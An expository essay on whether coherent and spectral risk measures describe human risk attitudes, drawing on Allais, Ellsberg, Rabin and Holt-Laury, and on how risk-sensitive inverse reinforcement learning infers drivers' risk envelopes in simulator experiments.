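Maurice Allais published a challenge to expected utility theory in 1953. In the usual version, people first choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble that pays $1 million with probability 0.89, $5 million with probability 0.10 and nothing with probability 0.01. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the sure $1 million in the first choice and the $5 million gamble in the second. No utility function allows both choices, because the second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option. This lowers the expected utility of both options by the same amount, so their ranking can't change.

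Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice, from 1987, leaves the value of money undistorted and distorts the probabilities. Spectral risk measures are the risk-averse cases of that theory, because they never give a worse quantile less weight than a better one. Carlo Acerbi proposed them in 2002 to represent an individual's risk aversion. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.2 to the mean prize and 0.8 to the mean prize in the worst 5% of cases. The table shows how she values Allais's options, in millions of dollars.

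| Option | Average | Mean of the worst 5% | Her value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 1 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly 1 million, some chance of 5 million or nothing | 1.39 | 0.8 | 0.918 |
| 11% chance of 1 million | 0.11 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 10% chance of 5 million | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

She makes both of the popular choices while valuing a million dollars at exactly a fifth of 5 million. CVaR alone can't produce this pattern. At levels of $\alpha$ above 0.9025, it ranks the riskier option higher in both pairs. At lower levels it ranks the certain million higher, but in the second pair it either ranks the two options equally or ranks the 11% chance higher.

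Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, use spectral risk measures to model the risk attitudes of people who use automated financial advisers. Their algorithm designs gambles, observes which one the client picks and narrows down a list of candidate attitudes. They tested it on simulated clients, so their results support the algorithm but don't show whether spectral measures describe real people's attitudes.

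### Ellsberg's urns

Spectral measures can't explain the preference for Ellsberg's known urn, because they depend only on the probability distribution of the costs. No single estimate of the unknown urn's mix fits both bets, and distorting the estimate doesn't help, because the larger probability stays larger. Explaining the preference takes a general risk envelope, which lets the chooser use a different distribution for each bet. Majumdar and Pavone recommend spectral measures for robots, but Singh and colleagues need the wider class of coherent measures to describe people who face unknown probabilities.

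Ellsberg proposed a hypothetical experiment with a $100 prize and predicted the answers by introspection. Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti (2008) report in *The Descriptive and Predictive Adequacy of Theories of Decision Making Under Uncertainty/Ambiguity* that experiments with real money have confirmed his prediction. But they point out that participants may distrust the experimenter, who could save money by rigging the unknown urn. Their choices would then reflect suspicion rather than a dislike of unknown probabilities.

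To remove the suspicion, Hey and colleagues used a Bingo Blower, a glass-sided box in which a fan keeps coloured table-tennis balls in constant motion. Participants could see the balls, but nobody could control which one came out. With 10 balls, participants could count each colour and work out the probabilities. With 20 they could count only some colours, and with 40 they couldn't count any. Each of the 48 participants made 162 choices between two bets on the colour of a ball, with payoffs of −£10, £10 or £100, and then played one of the chosen bets for real.

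Hey and colleagues fitted 12 models to each person separately and penalised models with more parameters. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility is the closest of the 12 to a coherent risk measure. It gives each person a set of probability distributions and a utility for the £10 prize, and ranks bets by their worst expected utility over the set. Prospect theory and decision field theory did best. Decision field theory is a version of expected utility in which people make more mistakes when the two bets have very different outcomes. Maxmin expected utility did almost as well as ordinary expected utility, as did two crude rules, one ranking bets only by their worst prize and the other only by their best.

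The analysis published in 2010 gave more weight to prediction and ranked the models differently. Its best models overall were maxmin expected utility; its mirror image, which takes the best expected utility over the set; and a mixture of the two. Majumdar and colleagues cite evidence that Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin model beats its competitors in single decisions, and they acknowledge that the winning version restricts the set of distributions more than their own model does. The success of the mirror-image model weakens this support, because it suggests that people may consider several distributions but that some of them then assume the best, which no coherent measure allows.

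Other studies are less favourable to sets of distributions:

- Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2014), in *An experimental test of prospect theory for predicting choice under ambiguity*, found that prospect theory predicted choices better than maxmin expected utility, its mirror image and the mixture.
- Georgalos, an economist at Lancaster University, used a Bingo Blower and decisions in two stages. Prospect theory again predicted best, while models with sets of distributions worked for only a very restricted group of participants.
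- Carbone, Dong and Hey, in *Elicitation of Preferences Under Ambiguity*, asked people to divide money among three accounts whose payoffs depended on a Blower. Expected utility with a single distribution fitted only slightly worse than maxmin expected utility.

Prospect theory can fit data more flexibly than a coherent risk measure can. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, complain that much of the literature estimates only some of the theory's parameters or borrows their values from earlier studies.

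The first Blower experiment couldn't test monotonicity because Hey and colleagues dropped every pair of bets in which one paid at least as much as the other on every colour. This removed 189 of the 351 pairs that three colours and three payoffs allow.

### Rabin's argument and Holt and Laury's payments

Matthew Rabin's theorem, which Singh and colleagues use against expected utility, follows from a short calculation. Suppose a person has a concave utility for wealth and, however rich she is, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. The last $100 she owns must then be worth more to her than the next $110. A dollar at the top of this $210 range is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom, and the value of a dollar keeps falling by at least that factor with every further $210. If a dollar is worth 1 to her now, even an unlimited gain is worth at most

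$$210\left(1 + \tfrac{10}{11} + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \dots\right) = 2{,}310.$$

Each dollar is worth more to her as she gets poorer, so by the same reasoning losing $2,000 lowers her utility by at least 3,111 units. She would therefore refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $1 billion.

A person who uses CVaR at $\alpha = 0.9$ gives the loss a weight of $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56. She also turns down the small bet, but accepts a possible loss of $2,000 if the possible gain is above $2,500. CVaR is positively homogeneous, so she demands $1.25 of gain for each dollar of loss at every scale. Rabin's argument assumes that a person refuses the small bet at every level of wealth, so it is weaker against a utility function for the winnings in one task, as in Lazzati and Metelli's model.

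Positive homogeneity therefore lets the coherent model avoid Rabin's conclusion, but it also implies that people are no more cautious about large bets than about small ones. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested this with a list of ten choices. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The higher payment has the same probability under both options, and that probability rises by 0.1 with each choice. A risk-neutral person chooses A the first four times and then switches to B, while a more cautious person switches later.

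Suppose a coherent decision-maker gives the lower payment a weight of $q$. She prefers B when

$$3.85 - 3.75q > 2.00 - 0.40q,$$

which means when $q$ is below about 0.55. With CVaR at $\alpha = 0.75$, this first happens at the sixth choice. If the experimenter multiplies every payment by 90, both sides of the inequality grow 90 times and she still switches at the sixth choice.

Holt and Laury's participants were already risk-averse with payments below $5. They became much more so when Holt and Laury multiplied the real payments by 20, 50 or 90, which raised the top prize to as much as $346.50. Scaling up hypothetical payments had no significant effect, so the change would not have shown up in a questionnaire.

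Harrison and colleagues (2005), in a comment on *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, objected to the order of the tasks. Participants had completed the list for small payments and for large hypothetical ones before the large real ones, so their earlier answers could have influenced the later ones. Holt and Laury (2005) then ran a new experiment in which each person completed the list at only one payment scale. Caution still rose significantly with real stakes, as it did in Harrison and colleagues' data.

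A defender of coherence can reply that the axioms apply to costs as people feel them, not to dollars. If losing $90 feels more than 90 times as bad as losing $1, multiplying the dollars by 90 multiplies the felt cost by more than 90. Majumdar and colleagues seem to intend something like this, since they describe expected utility as a special case of their model. But a cost function curved enough to explain caution over small sums has Rabin's problem again.

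There is also evidence against this reply. *Rationality on the rise* (2008), a working paper by Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues, reports that the curvature of utility can't explain why people become more risk-averse as gains get larger. Risk aversion grew mainly because a majority of people weighted probabilities differently when the stakes were high. A learner with one fixed envelope would miss that change. The convex risk functions in Li's program could represent it, because their penalty on pessimistic distributions matters less as the stakes grow.

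The same paper found no consistent change in risk aversion as potential losses grew. This result is more favorable to risk-sensitive IRL, which mostly deals with costs such as delays and collisions, although the losses in the study were sums of money.

### Lottery tickets and certain losses

If a coherent measure's envelope contains the true probabilities, the worst expected cost over the envelope can't be lower than the true expected cost. Such a measure therefore never ranks a gamble above a certain payment of its average. A person who uses it won't pay $2 for a lottery ticket that returns $1 on average, yet millions of people buy such tickets. (Some of them may be paying for the fun of it, which a cost function could include.)

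People also gamble to avoid losses. In hypothetical questions that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, 92% of respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. The gamble's average loss is 3,200, so a coherent measure whose envelope contains the true probabilities would assign it a higher risk than the certain loss.

The envelope might not contain the true probabilities, because Singh and colleagues assume that the demonstrator doesn't know them. An optimist's envelope could include only distributions that favour her. This explains someone who always bets on her lucky colour at roulette, but not someone who is happy to bet on red one night and black the next. Suppose she finds a one-chip bet on either colour at least as good as not playing. By subadditivity, she must then also accept betting one chip on each colour at once. That pair breaks even on red and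 black and loses both chips on zero, so she can accept it only if she assigns zero no probability, which would make her risk-neutral about bets on colour.

Prospect theory explains gambling on losses partly by the way people weight probabilities. In their 1992 version, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a loss with probability $p$ gets a typical weight of

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{0.69}}{\left(p^{0.69} + (1-p)^{0.69}\right)^{1/0.69}}.$$

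The table compares this weight with the one under CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$, for a gamble with a single possible loss.

| Probability of the loss | Weight in prospect theory | Weight under CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 1 |

Both models give rare losses more weight than their probability, and a loss with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 0.04 under each. They already differ at a probability of 0.1, where CVaR would need $\alpha = 0.59$ to match prospect theory. A spectral measure could follow the prospect curve for rare losses, because it doesn't depend on a single $\alpha$. Above a probability of about 0.37, prospect theory gives a loss less weight than its probability, which no spectral measure can do. Its weight of 0.67 at a probability of 0.8 makes the gamble on 4,000 feel like a loss of about 2,700, which is better than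 a certain loss of 3,000.

The risk attitude people show can also depend on how an experimenter asks the question. Holt and Laury had people choose between options because asking for buying or selling prices can dramatically change the risk attitude inferred from their answers. A risk measure assigns one number to an uncertain cost, regardless of how the cost is described.

### Advice for machines and descriptions of people

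None of this counts against the axioms as advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes descriptive theory, which concerns the choices people are disposed to make, from normative theory, which concerns the choices they ought to make. Majumdar and Pavone's paper is normative. It proposes axioms for robots and assumes that every cost is a sum of money. Its argument for monotonicity is that a robot shouldn't pick a controller that can only do worse, and this holds whatever people do in laboratories. Someone who buys lottery tickets may still want her car to drive cautiously.

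Majumdar and Pavone suggest that a robot could be given the spectral risk measure that best explains how people assess risk in the same field. The fitted measure would leave out people's departures from the axioms, which is useful if those departures are mistakes but makes the measure worse at predicting what people do. A driver who is late for a flight may overtake on a blind bend, much as Kahneman and Tversky's respondents gambled to avoid a certain loss. The model of Singh and colleagues cannot represent risk-seeking, so it would have to explain her overtaking by a very high cost of being late or by a risk envelope that leaves out the possibility of an oncoming car.

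Coherent risk measures approximate people's judgments reasonably well when the harm is rare and about equally bad each time, as in following another car on a motorway. People tend to overweight rare losses, as a coherent measure does, and positive homogeneity makes no difference while the stakes stay the same. The driver also doesn't know the probabilities, and a risk envelope can represent that uncertainty. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used money and did not put anyone in physical danger.

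Coherence is a poor approximation of how people treat large real gains, small chances of a prize, and chances to escape a loss that is already likely. It is also unreliable for predicting someone's behaviour at one level of stakes from her behaviour at another. A learner that has seen a driver avoid scrapes in a car park can predict her caution at 120 kilometres an hour only by assuming that caution doesn't grow with the stakes, but Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious when the stakes rose to a few hundred dollars.

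## Whether the inverse problem can be solved over many steps

A driver following an erratic car makes a new decision every second or two, and each decision affects the situation she faces next. For a single decision, the learner can bound her risk envelope with one linear program, but for a whole trip it first needs a definition of caution for a sequence of costs. It then needs a way to plan with that kind of caution, because it can't interpret her actions without knowing what a cautious plan would look like.

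### Static and nested risk

Static risk applies a risk measure once, to the total cost of the trip. Nested risk applies the measure afresh at every step, to the cost of that step plus the risk of everything after it. For a trip with two uncertain costs, $Z_1$ and then $Z_2$, the two definitions are

$$\text{static: } \rho(Z_1 + Z_2), \qquad \text{nested: } \rho\big(Z_1 + \rho_1(Z_2)\big),$$

where $\rho_1$ is the same measure with the probabilities that hold once the first event has happened. They agree for the expected cost, but in general they disagree for CVaR.

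Suppose a driver uses CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$. On half of all days she meets a traffic jam that costs her 10, and on the other days the road is clear and costs nothing. In the jam she can stay on the main road, which always adds a cost of 4, or turn onto a side road, which adds nothing with probability 3/4 and 12 with probability 1/4, for an average of 3.

When she plans at home, the worst half of days are exactly the days with a jam. Her static CVaR is therefore $10 + 3 = 13$ if she plans to take the side road and $10 + 4 = 14$ if she plans to stay, so she chooses the side road. Once she is in the jam, she applies CVaR to the costs that remain. The worst half of cases on the side road consists equally of the cost of 12, which has probability 0.25, and the cost of 0, so it averages 6. Staying costs 4, so she stays, abandoning her plan even though she had already allowed for the jam when she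 made it.

| When and how she judges | Plan to take the side road | Plan to stay on the main road |
|---|---|---|
| At home, static CVaR | 13 | 14 |
| In the jam, CVaR of the remaining cost | 6 | 4 |
| At home, nested CVaR | 16 | 14 |

Abandoning the plan can leave her worse off by her own standard. If she could have taken a train at a certain cost of 13.5, she would still have driven, because driving under the plan has a CVaR of 13. But she ends up staying on the main road, which raises the CVaR of driving to 14.

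A risk measure is time-consistent if it never produces such reversals. Under such a measure, if two plans cost the same today and one is at least as good in every situation that could arise tomorrow, that plan must be at least as good today. Static CVaR isn't time-consistent, because staying is better in the jam and no worse on a clear road, yet it looks worse from home. Singh and colleagues draw on Andrzej Ruszczyński's 2010 work for the result that consistent judgments over time require the nested form. Nesting prevents reversals because the outer measure is monotone and takes tomorrow's risk assessments as its costs, so lowering one of them can't raise the result. In the example, a driver who uses the nested measure values the jam at $10 + 4 = 14$ from the start, prefers the train at 13.5, and never plans to take a side road that she would refuse.

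The drawback is that a nested CVaR is harder to interpret than a static one. A static CVaR of 13 is the average cost of the worst half of days. The nested value of 16 for the side road doesn't have that meaning at $\alpha = 0.5$, though it happens to equal the average of the worst quarter of days. Each round of CVaR at level $\alpha$ can multiply a probability by up to $1/\alpha$, so ten steps at $\alpha = 0.5$ can give a sequence of bad events 1,024 times its actual probability. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which nested measures often led to overly conservative behaviour. The result also depends on how often the driver reassesses, so applying a level of 0.5 every second represents a very different attitude to an hour of driving than applying it every minute.

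What the learner infers from a demonstration depends on which definition it assumes. Suppose a driver uses static CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ and sticks to her plan, so she turns onto the side road. A learner that assumes nested CVaR interprets the turn as a preference for a gamble over a certain cost of 4. The gamble's CVaR is $3/\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ of at least 0.25, so the learner concludes that her $\alpha$ is above 0.75 and that she is much less cautious than she is.

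### Planning when the risk measure is known

Planning with nested risk is similar to risk-neutral planning. The planner still works backwards from the end, one state at a time, and only replaces each expected value with a risk measure. The best action depends on the current state, not on the past.

Planning for static CVaR requires some memory of the past, and researchers have tried two kinds. In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott proposed keeping track of the remaining cost budget. They start from the formula that RAIL also used, in which CVaR is a threshold $\nu$ plus $1/\alpha$ times the expected excess over it. If $\nu$ is a budget for the trip, the planner only has to minimise the expected cost above that budget, which is a risk-neutral problem once the state includes the remaining budget. A final search finds the best budget for the chosen $\alpha$. In the jam example, a budget of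 10 is one of the best choices. The jam uses all of it, so every further unit of cost counts as excess, and the static plan takes the side road because that minimises the average cost from then on.

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the risk level instead of a running total. CVaR at 0.5 doubles the weight on the jam, and multiplying the level by this factor gives $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, so the driver should be risk-neutral once she is in the jam, which leads to the same side road. The level is easier to handle because it always lies between 0 and 1, and a single table of actions by state and risk level seemed to give the best plan for every starting $\alpha$. Many later methods built on the idea. In 2023, Hau and colleagues published a small problem in which Chow's method returned the wrong policy.

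Godbout and Durand explain the failure with that same problem, which has two steps and a starting risk level of 0.5. The first step leads to one of two places with equal probability, and only one of them offers a choice of action. There, the policy from Chow and colleagues' method takes one action if the risk level is above 0.5 and another otherwise. CVaR is a worst case over ways of reweighting events, but in this method, putting more weight on the place with the choice also raises the risk level there, which changes the policy's action. The calculation therefore gives both places equal weight, and the level stays at 0.5.

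The actual policy then always takes the low-level action. The worst half of its trips are all the ones that pass through the place with the choice, so the correct weights are 2 and 0. Those weights would require a risk level of 1 there, but at that level the policy would have acted differently. No assignment of risk levels satisfies both requirements, and the method reports a lower risk than the policy has. This error can't occur for a policy that ignores the risk level.

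Godbout and Durand also prove that no algorithm could make the single table work. In the same problem, the best plans for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the choice at a running level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. They recommend computing a separate policy for each target level.

The budget method avoids this conflict but has other difficulties in problems without a fixed end. Its update gives no cost signal until the final budget is evaluated, so a learning algorithm can't easily tell which earlier action caused an overspend. Muni and colleagues also prove that the only bounded value function that solves the update is zero everywhere, which makes it useless for ranking actions.

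Their remedy is to charge each overspend when it happens. If $b$ is the remaining budget and $c$ the cost of the current step, the charge (translated from their rewards into costs) is

$$\max(c - b,\,0) - \max(-b,\,0),$$

the overspend after the step minus the overspend before it. With a budget of 6, the jam's cost of 10 brings a charge of 4, and a bad outcome on the side road brings a charge of 12. The two add up to the final overspend of 16, so the best policy is the same. With later costs discounted, this update has exactly one bounded solution, which is the correct one, and repeated updating reaches it from any bounded starting point.

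The remaining budget can take any value, so Muni and colleagues round it to a grid with spacing $\Delta$. They prove that, for discount factor $\gamma$ and rewards that are never positive, rounding changes the calculated CVaR by at most $\gamma\Delta/((1-\gamma)\alpha)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, this bound is 0.09 for a risk-neutral planner ($\alpha = 1$) and 1.8 at $\alpha = 0.05$, so planning for rarer events requires a finer grid to keep the same bound. One run covers every starting budget and therefore every $\alpha$, which doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem because that theorem concerns tables indexed by risk level.

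The method was tested on a grid where a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 points for entering a crater, and noise sometimes sends it the wrong way. With 5,000 budget levels, the cautious policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy at small $\alpha$, and they entered fewer craters as $\alpha$ fell. A version that learned from experience mostly matched the version that knew the transition probabilities, but they differed for $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switches from a short route to a longer and safer one. All the tests used small grids, and neural networks are left for future work.

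For inverse reinforcement learning, this suggests that fitting a static $\alpha$ is practical in a small problem with known costs, because one table would give the predicted actions for every $\alpha$. A learner that also had to infer the costs would need a new table for each candidate cost function. It would also need the probabilities of events, which the risk envelope doesn't require. Majumdar et al. and Singh et al. used the envelope instead.

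### One event, and reactions that nobody saw

Majumdar and colleagues simplify a trip by having the driver look ahead to only one uncertain event. Nature picks an event every $N$ time steps and holds it constant in between. In their game, the leader changes speed every two seconds. The driver's plan for each period has a "prepare" phase just before the change, in which she moves to a position from which she can recover, and a "react" phase after it. She solves

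$$\min \; C_{\text{prepare}} + \rho\big(C_{\text{react}}\big).$$

The preparation cost is certain, so by translation invariance it can be added outside the risk measure. When only one event is considered, static and nested risk are the same.

The demonstrator's plan contains one preparation and a separate reaction for each possible event. In the game the leader had five possible speeds, so the learner saw the preparation and only one of the five reactions. It needs all five, because the half-space it cuts from the envelope depends on the cost she would have incurred under each event.

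The learner can reconstruct the four missing reactions because, once the leader has moved, nothing in the demonstrator's model is uncertain until the period ends. Each missing reaction therefore solves a planning problem without chance, starting from the position she had reached. This uses Richard Bellman's principle that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal. The learner needs only her costs, which it has already inferred from the reactions it saw.

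Suppose the leader either brakes, which shortens the follower's gap by 4 metres, or does nothing. The follower can set her gap $s$ beforehand at no cost. After the leader acts, she can correct the gap by $u$ metres. The correction costs $u^2$, and the remaining distance from her ideal gap of 5 metres costs its square. If the gap is wrong by $e$ before she corrects it, her best correction is half the error, and the total cost is $e^2/2$.

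The learner sees her wait at 6.6 metres. The leader does nothing, and she closes the gap by 0.8 metres, at a total cost of 1.28. If the leader had braked, her gap would have been 2.6 metres. The learner calculates that she would have opened it by 1.2 metres, at a total cost of 2.88. For a weight $v$ on braking, the expected cost as a function of her initial gap is

$$v\,\frac{(s-9)^2}{2} + (1-v)\,\frac{(s-5)^2}{2}.$$

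Its derivative is $s - 5 - 4v$, which is zero at 6.6 metres only if $v = 0.4$. The expected cost is then 1.92, and the cut $2.88v + 1.28(1-v) \le 1.92$ simplifies to $v \le 0.4$, the same upper bound as in the one-step example.

The linear program took about 0.1 seconds for each two-second period on a 2015 laptop, so the learner could in principle solve it while the person was still driving. Predicting the driver's next actions with the inferred envelope took 1 to 3 seconds, which can be longer than the period. Majumdar and colleagues used general-purpose software in MATLAB, so faster code might bring prediction under two seconds.

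An error in the inferred costs makes the reconstruction of the missing reactions wrong, so the cut may remove part of the driver's true envelope, and nothing later restores it. The method also requires her to know when the next event will come, even if events are irregular. Majumdar and colleagues leave uncertain timing to later work. A driver who doesn't know when the leader will brake may keep a steady long gap instead of dropping back just before each change.

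### What changes when the driver looks two events ahead

A driver who looks further ahead reacts to one event while preparing for the next. In the example, let $m$ be her gap after the first event. She can correct it by $u$ at a cost of $u^2$, and then the leader may brake again, after which she makes a final correction as before. Her best first correction is now

$$u = \frac{5 + 4v - m}{3},$$

where $v$ is the weight that she puts on the second braking. When the learner reconstructs a reaction that it didn't see, it has to know $v$, which is part of the envelope that it is trying to infer.

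The learner may not be able to find $v$ from the reaction it saw, because the worst distribution in her envelope can differ between the branch that happened and the others. If her corrected gap is below 7 metres, braking is the costlier event, and she puts as much weight on it as her envelope allows. Above 7 metres, the costlier event is that the leader does nothing and leaves her far behind.

In the optimality conditions for the multi-step problem, the unknown weights multiply the costs of unknown plans, which depend on further unknown weights. In the one-step problem, unknown costs could be handled by treating each product as a single new variable. That doesn't help here, because the costs depend on the unseen actions through squares and other nonlinear functions. Singh and colleagues conclude that extending the method this way gives an intractable non-convex problem.

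Non-convexity would also undermine the guarantee that a cut never removes part of her true envelope. That guarantee depends on finding the highest ceiling among all candidates, but a solver may stop at a lower, local maximum.

### An envelope with movable faces

Singh and colleagues stop cutting and fit an envelope of a chosen shape to the data. They fix the directions of its faces in advance and learn how far inward each face lies:

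$$\mathcal{P}_r = \{v : a_j^T v \le b_j - r_j \;\text{ for } j = 1,\dots,M\},$$

where $v$ ranges over the probability distributions on the events. The vector $a_j$ gives the direction of face $j$, $b_j$ is the largest value that $a_j^T v$ can take, and $r_j$ is the learned offset. When every offset is zero, the envelope contains all distributions and the driver is a worst-case planner.

The driving study uses four events and eight faces, one upper and one lower for each event. If the upper face for braking has an offset of 0.6, braking can have a weight of at most 0.4, and if its lower face has an offset of 0.1, the weight is at least 0.1. These faces can represent CVaR at every level, since its envelope limits the weight of each event separately. A spectral measure that mixes several levels of CVaR may also need a limit on the combined weight of two events, which none of the eight faces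 provides. Adding faces in more directions would provide this limit, and with enough directions the method can represent any polytope.

The second simplification limits the driver to a short list of control sequences, each a fixed course of steering and acceleration for a whole 1.5-second period. Maximum-entropy IRL compares her choice with every alternative, and each alternative would otherwise be a whole policy for the period. Singh and colleagues get the list by clustering her recorded inputs and keeping the centres, 15 for the first period and 5 for the second. As a result, the modelled driver can't react to an event within the period in which it happens. She can only allow for it in advance and respond in the next period.

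### The recursion for two periods

Let $\hat u$ be the sequence that she chooses now, $j$ the event that follows, $\hat u'$ her sequence in the second period and $k$ the event after that. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the costs of the two periods. The learner works backwards. For every way in which the first period could go, and for every second sequence, it computes

$$\tau_2(\hat u, j, \hat u') = \max_{v \in \mathcal{P}_r} \sum_k v_k\, C_2(\hat u, j, \hat u', k).$$

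It then combines the second sequences into a single number for each first event and assesses the first period:

$$\tau_1(\hat u) = \max_{v \in \mathcal{P}_r} \sum_j v_j \Big[ C_1(\hat u, j) + \operatorname{softmin}_{\hat u'}\, \tau_2(\hat u, j, \hat u') \Big].$$

This is nested risk, with the same envelope at both events. The soft minimum, $-\log \sum e^{-\tau_2}$, replaces the ordinary minimum because it changes smoothly with the costs, so the learner can compute derivatives.

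Suppose there are two events, braking and no braking, and the envelope caps the weight on braking at 0.4. For some first sequence, the second-period costs are as follows.

| First event | Second sequence | Cost if the leader then doesn't brake | Cost if it brakes | $\tau_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Stay close | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Braking | Drop back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No braking | Stay close | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
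| No braking | Drop back | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the first period costs 1 if the leader brakes and 0 otherwise. With an ordinary minimum, the total is $1 + 3 = 4$ with braking and 1 without, so the first sequence has a risk of $0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 1 = 2.2$. With the soft minimum, the totals are 3.87 and 0.31, and the risk is 1.73. The soft minimum is lower than the cost of either option because each additional option lowers the result of its formula. In their experiments, Singh and colleagues instead used an average that gives lower-cost sequences more weight, which they found more stable numerically. In the example, this average gives a risk of 2.30 when the weights are proportional to $e^{-\tau_2}$.

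### Likelihood and updates

The learner replaces each recorded period with the nearest sequence on the list, $\hat u^*_d$, and assumes that the driver picks sequences with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\tau_1(\hat u)}$, as in the Boltzmann model. Because she replans every period, it treats the $D$ recorded periods as separate choices. It then looks for the offsets $r$ and cost weights $c$ that maximise

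$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big[-\beta\,\tau_1(\hat u^*_d) - \log \sum_{\hat u} e^{-\beta\,\tau_1(\hat u)}\Big].$$

Each $\tau_1$ in this expression starts from the driver's position at the beginning of period $d$. The derivatives come from the linear programs. In the first row of the table, pushing the upper face for braking inward by 0.01 lowers the ceiling from 0.40 to 0.39 and moves 0.01 of probability from a cost of 6 to a cost of 1, so $\tau_2$ falls by 0.05. A face that the worst distribution doesn't touch has a derivative of zero. The derivative for a cost weight is the expected total of its feature under the worst distribution. The learner computes these derivatives for the last period, then carries them back to the first period.

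Each update lowers the cost of the sequence she chose relative to the alternatives. The learner updates the offsets by projected gradient ascent. It takes a small step in the direction that raises the likelihood, then moves to the nearest offsets for which the envelope isn't empty. (The envelope would be empty if, for example, the floors added up to more than 1.) The learner updates the cost weights by entropic mirror descent, which multiplies each weight by a positive factor that depends on the likelihood's derivative with respect to that weight, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The weights therefore stay positive.

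An envelope that moves in this way can grow as well as shrink, so data from the follower's other periods can outweigh a single lapse.

Singh and colleagues give up pruning's outer bound and its convergence theorem. The likelihood isn't convex, so the search can end at a local maximum. It also has kinks where a linear program has several solutions, which they handle with two practical fixes. When a face lies so far out that it has no effect, they push it inward in steps of 0.01, and when the costs line up exactly with a face, they change the costs slightly. Their evidence that the method still works is how well it predicted ten people in a driving simulator.

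### How the work grows

The recursion requires solving a separate linear program for every combination of a first sequence, a first event and a second sequence. With 15 first sequences, 4 events and 5 second sequences, that makes 300 programs for the second period, plus 15 for the first. The table gives the counts for other cases.

| Periods ahead | Events | Sequences per period | Linear programs per recorded period |
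|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15, 5 | 315 |
| 2 | 8 | 15, 5 | 615 |
| 2 | 4 | 15, 15 | 915 |
| 3 | 4 | 15, 5, 5 | 6,315 |
| 4 | 4 | 15, 5, 5, 5 | 126,315 |

A minute of driving contains 40 periods, so a single update in the first case takes 12,600 linear programs. Each further period of lookahead multiplies the work by about the number of events times the number of sequences, which is 20 here. Adding events or sequences increases the work much less than looking further ahead.

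Little of this growth comes from risk sensitivity. A risk-neutral learner with the same horizon has to go through the same tree, with an average in place of each linear program. For the eight faces in the driving study, the program is also simple to solve by giving every event its lowest allowed weight, then assigning the remaining weight to the highest-cost events first, up to their ceilings. The tree grows because ten continuous variables describe the two cars, so different histories almost never lead to exactly the same state. With a modest number of states, nested planning could assess each state once per step, and the work would grow in proportion to the horizon.

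Continuous events are harder to handle. A learner could replace "the leader brakes" with 50 strengths of braking, but the envelope would then have about 100 offsets, and a minute of driving contains only 40 events. A family such as CVaR has one parameter however many events there are. But it describes the driver relative to a known probability distribution, so unlike the envelope, it can't represent someone who doesn't know how likely each event is.

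## What the driving and robot experiments found

Two driving studies, each with ten participants, compared a learner that infers a risk envelope with a risk-neutral one. Majumdar and colleagues used a joystick game, and Singh and colleagues used a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In both studies, the risk-sensitive model predicted most participants' behavior better, but some of the evidence is hard to interpret as a measure of their attitudes to risk.

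### The joystick game

Both cars moved forward at 20 metres per second, and the joystick changed the follower's speed by up to 10 m/s in either direction. Every two seconds the leader chose one of five behaviours at random. It held its speed with probability 0.65, sped up by 5 m/s with probability 0.025, slowed by 7.5 m/s with probability 0.025, and drifted to one side or the other with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1.

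The participants' main task was to follow the leader as closely as possible. A bar on the screen showed a score that depended on the gap, and Majumdar and colleagues warned them of "significant penalties" for passing the leader. A second bar counted down to the leader's next change, so participants knew when each change would come. They also knew the five behaviours, but not the probabilities. Each participant practised for three minutes, one of them behind the erratic leader, and then drove for two more. The first of these two minutes provided the training data and the second the test data, with 30 leader actions in each.

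Some participants dropped back just before each change and closed up again once they saw what the leader did, while others stayed close throughout. The risk-neutral model didn't predict the retreat, because it gave the leader's slowing a weight of only 0.025, and it underestimated the gap of the most cautious drivers. The risk-sensitive model predicted the retreat but underestimated its size. The table gives the error in predicting the following distance.

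| Participant | Risk-sensitive model | Risk-neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 5.7 |

Each of these numbers is the square root of the sum of squared errors over the 21 recorded moments of a two-second period. Dividing by 4.6 gives a typical error of 2.5 metres for an entry of 11.6 and 1.2 metres for 5.6.

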